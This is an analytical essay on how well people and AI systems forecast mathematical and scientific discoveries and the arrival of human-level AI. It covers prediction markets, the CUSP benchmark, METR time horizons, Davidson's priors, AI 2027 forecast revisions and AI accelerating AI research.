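Other lists give different rates because people chose the problems differently. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release included claimed results on 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), for which language models compared problems in pairs to judge their importance. The ranking does not measure difficulty and is not meant to forecast which problems will be solved next.

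### Forecasts after 6 October

Popper's argument explains why nobody in July could have described the proof, but it doesn't explain the forecasters' dates. By 7 October, anyone could see that one model had produced hundreds of results in a few weeks, including the greatest advance on the Riemann hypothesis in many decades.

*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who had hoped at most that someone would widen the sliver at the edge of the strip. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that nobody had imagined anyone proving so strong a partial result without proving the whole hypothesis. If he was right, the partial result should have made a full proof look much closer. Yet the date Tao gave ten days later implied a hazard no higher than the crowd's had been in July.

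A forecaster could reasonably have worried that the method behind 7/8 would get stuck, as work on gaps between primes had. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, the first finite bound. Other mathematicians cut the bound to 246 within about a year, but it stayed there for at least a decade, above the 2 that the twin prime conjecture requires.

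AI's recent record on the top 500 problems gives a rough idea of what a good forecaster should have said in October. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems in its release. If that share also holds for the 90 that came from the top 500, AI had solved about 57 of the 500 in the four and a half months since May, a hazard rate of about 0.32 a year. A forecaster who thought the Riemann hypothesis half as likely to be solved as an average problem on the list would have used 0.16, which gives a median date of early 2031 and about a 4% chance of a proof by the end of 2026.

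So a forecaster who updated well would still have been surprised, but by about four years instead of nine. In November, the crowd's hazard was half this estimate, and Tao's was about a fifth of it. The rest of the error came from not knowing that Alpöge and Claude were about to combine two ideas, which no one could have learned from public records.

In *Open problems, open mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Auffinger (2026) wrote on 22 September that nobody could predict where mathematics would be in three months. A hazard rate near 0.3 a year is more useful, since it gives an average problem on the list about a 7% chance of being solved in that time. But he was right that the old base rates had stopped working.

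### The P versus NP market

In the week after the Riemann proof, the odds on real-money prediction markets that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the first figure was too low and the new one is an overreaction.

Price moves this large should be rare. Suppose a trader buys a contract at 5 cents that pays $1 if someone solves the problem in time, and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 50 cents. In a fair market the trader can't expect a profit, so the chance of the price reaching 50 cents is at most one in ten. Either something that unlikely happened, or one of the market's prices was wrong.

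The jump from 5% to 50% also requires very strong evidence, because it moves the odds from 1:19 to 1:1. The week's news would have to be 19 times as likely if someone will solve P versus NP by the end of 2027 as if nobody will. Anyone who had already raised their estimates in October should have found the Riemann proof much less informative than that.

In late November Claude proved that VP and VNP differ, which settles an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* reports that the solution came with a persuasive 70-page paper. The proof bears more directly on P versus NP than the Riemann hypothesis does, and may justify part of the rise.

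The market's prices for different dates were hard to reconcile. They implied a 16% chance of a solution in the last 37 days of 2026, a hazard rate of 1.7 a year. If the chance by the end of 2027 was 50%, the hazard rate for 2027 was only about 0.5. These prices would make sense if traders thought that someone already had a proof and was about to announce it, as Alpöge was in the days before 20 November. Otherwise the short-term price was too high.

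The 50% price for P versus NP is close to what the hazard of 0.77 for an average problem among the 100 most discussed would imply, which is about a 57% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. The old price of 5% implied a hazard of about 0.05, similar to what the Metaculus crowd had given the Riemann hypothesis in July. Within a week, bettors had gone from odds typical of summer forecasts to odds typical of a famous problem in late 2026. P versus NP is probably harder than a typical famous problem, because complexity theorists have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle it.

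## AI systems that try to predict discoveries

Most of the forecasters who missed the date of the Riemann proof were people. By autumn 2026, AI systems could forecast ordinary news events about as well as the best human forecasters. Popper argued that no predictor can foretell its own future knowledge. This does not rule out a machine forecasting human science, but the machines tested so far are much worse at this than at forecasting the news.

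### Ordinary questions

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that splits the question into parts, searches the news and combines several estimates. On 5 September 2026 such systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants whose questions included the price of Brent crude oil. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports.

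The cup does not always attract the best human forecasters, so Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professionals, whose forecasts the bots cannot see. On a question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability).

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20 against the professionals, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than they did. By summer 2026 it averaged −0.26, a difference of about 0.3%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

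AI systems have also caught up with superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. In July, several were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One ranked above the superforecasters even on questions from prediction markets, which often need judgement about one-off events.

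The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But it also points out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten those prices by August. Forecasters who stay close to the market price will have similar scores however good or bad their own judgement is, and most scientific discoveries have no market price to copy.

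AI forecasters also gain a lot from reading more than people can. For one cup question, a bot interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Wide reading helps less with forecasting an idea that nobody has written down.

Companies already sell forecasts about science. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked one AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes and produced an estimate of 7%, at a cost of $8. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The similarity of these estimates doesn't show that they are accurate, and nobody can score them until 2040.

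### How CUSP turns papers into questions

A quicker test is to ask a model about discoveries made after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called CUSP, which contains 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The natural science advances came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances came from lists of popular papers and records of benchmark scores. The researchers dated each paper by its first public appearance, including any preprint.

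A language model split each paper's summary into the problem, the method and the result. It left out any names introduced in the paper, since these would give the answer away. It then wrote four kinds of questions, a second model checked them, and people checked a sample. After these checks, 17,429 questions remained.

One of the papers, from December 2025, was about the receptor through which morphine and fentanyl relieve pain. The receptor works with a protein that binds and releases a small molecule called GTP. The researchers found drugs that favour release over binding. In mice, one of these drugs strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

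GPT-5.4, whose training ended in August 2025, got all the scored questions about this paper wrong. It said no when asked whether anyone would show the result by December 2025, but yes when asked about an altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen pain relief. It chose the wrong mechanism from four options and predicted that the result would appear in November 2029. For the fourth kind of question, it had to design its own method, which another language model marked out of ten.

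The table shows how the six models did on advances after their cutoffs.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Other five models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen by a given date? | 49.1% | 45.3% to 52.6% | 50% |
| Which of four mechanisms will work? | 79.2% | 43.4% to 69.9% | 25% |
| Design a method (out of 10) | 5.04 | 3.26 to 4.18 | – |
| When will it happen? (0 to 1) | 0.270 | 0.178 to 0.500 | – |

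The models chose the right mechanism four times out of five, but the question already described the successful method and listed it with three others, so little of the content was left to predict. Wu and colleagues report that when the models had to propose a method themselves, their designs were often plausible but seldom close to what researchers went on to do. The evidence for that lack of closeness is weaker than the finding suggests, because the marking guide defines the relevant mark, "alignment", as how directly a design addresses the stated problem, not how closely it matches the researchers' method.

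The near-chance results on whether an advance would happen are also hard to interpret. The altered claims count as false because the paper's summary does not support them, but a claim missing from the summary can still be true. In a separate test on 500 advances, GPT-5.4 got only 60% of these questions right even though it could search the whole web, including the papers themselves. Many of its errors may therefore come from the questions rather than from poor forecasting.

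### Scoring a date

CUSP scores a predicted date by

score = exp(−0.1 × d),

where d is the number of months between the prediction and the actual date, in either direction. An exact answer scores 1, an answer seven months out scores about 0.5, and one two years out scores 0.09. GPT-5.4's answer about the pain drugs was 47 months late and scored less than 0.01.

All six models predicted dates that were too late on average. The median error ranged from four months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. A rule that always gave the average date of the advances being tested beat every model. On GPT-5.4's set, the rule scored 0.857 and the model scored 0.270.

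That comparison is harsher on the models than it looks, because the rule took its date from the correct answers, while the models were not given the window in which the advances fell. GPT-5.4's cutoff was August 2025 and the collection ends in March 2026, so every advance in its set came within seven months. Someone who knew only that window could answer December 2025 every time and never be more than three months out. If the advances were spread evenly, that answer would score 0.85 on average, almost exactly the same as the rule.

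The same selection makes good forecasts look late. Suppose 100 possible advances each have a constant chance of happening per month, with a median wait of three years. About 13 of them will happen in the first seven months, and only those 13 can enter the test. A forecaster who correctly gave the three-year median for all 100 would be 29 to 36 months late on each of the 13. LLaMA 3.3 had the best date score and the worst score on mechanisms, which suggests that a habit of naming early dates helped date scores more than understanding the science did.

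The formula also rewards early answers. For an advance with that same constant hazard, the single date with the highest expected score is about 14 months away, because the advance is more likely to arrive in the first month than in any later one. A model that reported its own median estimate of three years would have a lower expected score.

Selection does not explain every late forecast. In April 2026, before anyone knew the answer, Wu and colleagues asked the models when AI would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. The record was then 79.6%, so the question was about routine progress. All the models named dates later than May, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%.

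### Predicting which topics will meet

Another group of researchers forecasts which topics scientists will combine, not what they will find. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) drew a network of research concepts for each year since 1990, starting with quantum computing. They linked two concepts if enough of that year's papers included both. The minimum was two papers in the early years and seven in 2023. A program then learned to predict from the shape of past networks which pairs would be linked one to five years later.

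One of the most useful clues was the Adamic–Adar index, which adds up the neighbours that two concepts share and gives more weight to the rare ones:

index = sum over shared neighbours of 1 / ln(number of links the neighbour has).

A shared neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43 to the score, and one with 1,000 links adds 0.14. Two topics that both connect to an obscure technique are more likely to become linked than two that both connect to "algorithm".

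The researchers measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the program ranked a random pair of concepts that ended up linked above a random pair that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The program scored between 0.954 and 0.967 in quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and brain implants.

A program can score this high and still raise many false alarms, because most pairs of concepts are never linked. Suppose 1,000 of a million pairs will be linked. A program that scores 0.96 might flag 800 of them along with about 5% of the rest, or some 50,000 pairs, so only about one flagged pair in 63 would be right. The program also gets credit for predicting that existing links will last. In forecasts five years ahead, the strongest predictor was whether the pair was already linked.

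Even when the program predicts a link correctly, we learn little about the discovery. It predicted that quantum annealing, which uses quantum effects to search for good solutions, would appear more often alongside logistics, but not whether it would plan delivery routes better than an ordinary computer. Maillart and colleagues say that they forecast what comes before a breakthrough, and they have not yet tested whether the predicted links lead to important papers.

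A program of this kind can miss a major discovery such as nuclear fission. After 1934 it would probably have correctly predicted more papers on uranium and neutrons, but it would probably not have linked uranium with barium, the pairing that revealed fission.

### A limit in the world or in the models

Current models could be forecasting dates poorly because nobody can know the dates in advance, or because the models are bad at working them out. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by controlling what the models could read. On advances after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 had a date score of 0.24 with no search, 0.31 when it could search only material from before the cutoff, and 0.75 when it could search everything. They call the first gain, 0.07, a knowledge gap and the second, 0.44, a forecasting gap.

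However, a model with unrestricted search can find the paper and read its date. The larger gap of 0.44 therefore doesn't measure bad forecasting, because it also reflects information that no forecaster could have had in advance.

People made better predictions than GPT-4o about 100 AI advances from the benchmark when given the same evidence. They scored 0.65 on dates, against the model's 0.54. They were right 73% of the time on whether an advance would happen, against 52.5%, and 67% of the time on mechanisms, against 40%. This suggests that the evidence supported better predictions than the model made. However, the participants answered after many of the advances had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but they still knew roughly how far AI had come. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and GPT-5.4 did far better on mechanisms across the whole benchmark.

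There is a similar dispute over whether AI systems doing ordinary forecasting will level off near the best humans or go far beyond them, which Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Daniel Reeves makes the case for levelling off. He co-wrote a 2010 study of sports results and film takings in which prediction markets had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models, so perhaps most of the remaining error is chance.

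Alexander is about 70% confident that AI will far surpass people. He says sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, for instance by capping what teams can spend on salaries. In Reeves's sports data, markets had Brier scores 0.04 better than always guessing 50%. Metaculus professionals, who mostly answer questions about world politics, beat that baseline by 0.13.

Alexander also makes rough guesses at the upper limit AI forecasters might reach, on a scale where random guessing scores −20, professionals score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it will reach 56. If it beats the Samotsvety group by as much as that group beats ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65. Professionals are 46% of the way from guessing to perfection, and AI would be 63% or 71% of the way. Alexander offers these as analogies,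 and the next gain may not be the same size as an earlier one.

He suggests that some questions involve almost no chance. Someone who understood AI and economics well enough might know whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. A conjecture looks like an even better example, since whether it has a proof is already settled. But knowing when a proof will come may require understanding the conjecture well enough to prove it.

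Good forecasters have done worst at predicting AI's own progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to a November post on Astral Codex Ten. Some experts treat such misses as a single correlated error. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly fails for AI. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't fix the problem, because the forecaster raises every estimate about AI without working out what would follow.

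A funding agency would also want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a working fusion plant if the agency doubles the budget. About a year before Alexander's post, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Nobody has had time to test AI systems on forecasts many years ahead.

### When the predictor makes the discoveries

An AI far enough ahead of human researchers could predict what they would discover, as Clifford Cocks could have done for university cryptographers. It would still not know its own next discovery.

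In 2026 AI systems began to make many of the discoveries themselves, so a model that forecasts mathematical discoveries is now partly forecasting its own work. For instance, Claude gave a very low estimate for a Riemann proof that it helped to find.

A model can use its own record to estimate how often it will succeed. OpenAI's model, for example, got results on about 9% of the problems behind the October release. Anyone, including the model, could use that rate as the chance of a result on another problem of the same kind. A stronger model would need a new estimate, which can't be made this way until it has tried some problems.

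## Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities

An AI's record on past problems can help forecast its next theorem. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so it has no such record, and nobody can yet check the dates people give for it. For now, we can judge those dates only by how people arrived at them. Deutsch holds that no method can supply such a date, but forecasters have tried base rates, trends and models of AI research itself.

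### What the dates refer to

People define "AGI" differently. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

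On 25 November, Shane Legg, another founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Legg uses the term for a machine that can do the mental work an ordinary person typically can, which is a much lower bar than rediscovering relativity. In a 2011 interview, he had already given even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

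Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Researchers surveyed by Grace, Stewart and colleagues in autumn 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Others in the same survey were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and gave the same chance for 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before. The researchers answered before reasoning models existed, and would probably give earlier dates today.

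### Base rates for something that has never happened

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

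The simplest answer is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives something that has failed n times a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next try. After 70 failed years that is 1 in 72. But the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% within ten, and ambitious projects almost never go that fast. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, f:

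chance in the next year = 1 / (1/f + n)

With f = 1/300 and n = 70, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance of success within the next k years is k / (1/f + n + k − 1), which gives the last column.

| First-year chance f | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
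| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The formula is Lindy's law with imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. Choosing f = 1/300 adds 299 imaginary years before research began in 1956. With the 70 real years, the total is 369, so the median further wait is also 369 years. Most of that wait comes from the choice of f, and the 70 years of actual failure change the forecast fairly little.

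Davidson used four reference classes to estimate f. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. In a list of 11 that succeeded, the median completion time was 75 years. From this class, Davidson drew a cautious estimate of 1/300, an optimistic one of 1/50 and a lower bound of 1/3,000. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest an f below 1/130. The technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 also limit how high f can be, because applying a high f to all of them would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade.

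The fourth class was famous mathematical conjectures, with f at about 1/170. It had the best data, but Davidson considered it the least relevant to AGI. It has also proved the least stable, because the rate at which people and AI settle famous problems rose roughly seventyfold in 2026.

The forecast also depends on the unit used to count trials. Besides calendar years, Davidson counted researcher-years and the computation used for the largest AI systems, treating each fixed percentage increase as one trial. Both were growing fast, so a decade contained many more than ten trials. With similar starting assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2021, was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. Davidson's weighted average was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

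A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's method, called the method useless because AI research had no clear "first trial". The method avoids part of this problem by letting a forecaster fix the chance of success over the first 20 years, say at 10%, after which it hardly matters whether a trial is a month or a year. It doesn't help a forecaster who has no idea what that chance should have been.

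A bigger limitation is that the person in isolation never learns what AI can do. The formula gives the same chance for 2027 whether the best AI of 2026 plays checkers or proves the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to revise using such evidence. To move from 8% to 50%, they would need evidence 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not (92/8 = 11.5). Legg's 65% before 2028 amounts to a hazard of about 0.95 a year, about 350 times the formula's 0.27%. Part of the gap comes from Legg's easier definition, and the rest has to come from what AI can already do.

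### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure how close AI has come to human abilities is METR's time horizon. METR first timed skilled people on software tasks. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and counted an attempt as failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. This probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because it leaves out failed attempts. AI models then tried the same tasks with no time limit.

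METR fits a curve to each model's results. If p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people a time t, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

where b measures how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals H. For 80% success the left-hand side is 1.39, so if b is 0.6 the task must be 2.3 halvings shorter, or about a fifth of H. A horizon of five hours does not mean that the AI works for five hours. It means that the AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about that long.

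The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly two hours for o3 in 2025. When METR published the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon among leading models had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the set of tasks, and progress since 2024 then looked much faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on the update, estimates growth since 2024 at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of AI companies' computation.

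At the start of 2026, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the older growth rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, which soon looked far too low.

The measure becomes less certain as models improve. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the revised set that take more than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. Once a model completes nearly every task, its horizon depends on how the fitted curve continues past the longest tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

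The length of the measured horizon also depends on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* measures horizons on a different set of problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's recent rate. But its horizon for o3-pro is almost 12 hours, whereas METR's for the closely related o3 is less than two hours. Forecasts of when AI will reach a one-month horizon would therefore differ by more than a year between the two sets of tasks.

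### From a horizon to a date

A horizon is not yet a forecast of AGI. The forecaster must assume which horizon counts as human-level, and then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon).

On 8 May 2026, METR published an 80% time horizon of about 3.1 hours. The table starts from that figure and counts 2,000 working hours as a year.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
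|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | September 2029 | April 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | October 2031 | June 2029 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | September 2032 | December 2029 |

If the required horizon is one year, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes the forecast date more than two years earlier. Requiring a horizon of one month instead of one year makes the date 14 to 25 months earlier, depending on the doubling time. METR's data can help settle the doubling time but not the required horizon, because nobody has seen an AI do a researcher's whole job, so nobody has been able to measure the horizon that job requires.

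The doubling time might also keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the year-long horizon arrives in June 2028 instead of June 2029. On this assumption the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in September 2029. An infinite horizon could mean that an AI had become as reliable as people at tasks of any length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers.

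### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published more revisions than almost any other forecasters. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but many readers took it as the date the team expected. According to Astral Codex Ten at publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and other team members had medians up to the early 2030s. The medians were later than the most likely year because the possible dates extend much further after that year than before it.

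Their milestones have changed along with their dates. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A harder milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The team uses "AGI" to mean a "top-expert-dominating AI", which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

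| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that takes off (Kokotajlo), AGI (Lifland) | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

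Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025, as AI Futures Project corrected and replaced its model. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why its forecasts moved to earlier dates in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, based on his impression of Claude Opus 4.6 after using it. At four months per doubling, that second change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

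By August the team preferred another method, which uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. But Kokotajlo thought that the present uplift could be as low as 1.04, on the basis of a METR experiment. Starting from there takes about 44 months and gives April 2030.

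A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) noted that the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year by the end of 2031, about as much as the world economy produces. Nobody knows what revenue would signal AGI. If $1 trillion a year were enough, the same growth rate would put AGI in autumn 2028.

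The three methods gave similar dates in August, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the numbers for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted they might have been biased without knowing it.

METR reported in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by that month. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, with a 35% to 65% chance of AGI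 before 2028.

Discarding 96% of a model's runs and trusting the rest is risky. The remaining runs have unusual settings, and a forecaster can't tell whether those settings are right or the model leaves something out. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and with a lower value, different runs would have remained and the forecast date would have been later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and suspects that some forecasters are overreacting after updating too slowly earlier in the year.

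The condition about slowing down could also make the forecasts impossible to score. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow their work, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. If companies or governments slow down and no such AI appears in 2027, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition was not met, as fusion power planners could after 1976.

### When AI speeds up AI research

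AI progress is harder to extrapolate than chip density or solar prices because AI now does part of the research that improves it. How fast it improves therefore depends on how good it already is, which is what forecasters are trying to predict.

METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff between August and October 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup.

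METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Lifland and colleagues used this to calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR would not be surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

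Few outsiders had expected such a large speed-up. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The higher estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, and someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

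Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but it does not contradict a doubling of the company's pace. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole then goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast, because the unchanged half takes as long as ever. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed until it could also help with the other half.

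The same arithmetic may explain why Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and investment. But in the same month Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, according to *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist. By the end of November the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling it a major factor in recent gains. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different indices, so the difference between their results could be real or could come from the measurements. Either way, a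 doubling at Anthropic can't yet be generalized to the whole field.

A milestone that is four years away at the old pace would take 2.1 years at 1.9 times that pace, and 3.1 or 1.3 years at the low and high ends of METR's range. If the pace starts at 1.9 times the old one and doubles every year, the wait is also 1.3 years. Forecasters who agree on how much progress a milestone requires can therefore differ by years on when it will be reached.

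AI progress will keep speeding up only if better tools accelerate research by more than the problems get harder. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but the next generation takes 1.5 times as much research to build. Each generation then takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next takes nine months, and the total stays under four years however many generations follow. If each generation instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, the waits grow from 12 months to 15 and then 19. One year of data from one company is not enough to reliably distinguish these two cases. The second is plausible, since research on computer chips became much less productive over the decades.

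Popper's argument partly applies here. To know how much a future AI will speed up research, a forecaster would need to know something about the ideas it will have. Forecasters work around this by extrapolating the trend in the speed-up, but at Anthropic that trend covers about a year.

### No reference class and no tested model

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as insurers do with records of similar drivers, or to a reliable theory, as astronomers do with the physics of asteroids. Forecasters have neither for extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the estimates guesses that look like measurements. They argue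 that a government that imposes burdens on people because of such an estimate cannot explain it to them.

They do not extend this objection to all forecasts. They say that putting numbers on predictions is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI. The objection applies partly to dates for AGI. Past inventions are a closer match for AGI than the extinction of other animals is for our own, but Davidson's reference classes still allowed values of f that differ by a factor of 60. The AI Futures Project's model makes predictions that people can check within months, and so far these checks have led to large changes.

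Lacking a good reference class, Davidson uses several poor ones and treats each as merely suggestive. This is reasonable if their errors are unrelated. But it would not have protected a forecaster against a change such as AI doing the research, which affects inventions and conjectures alike.

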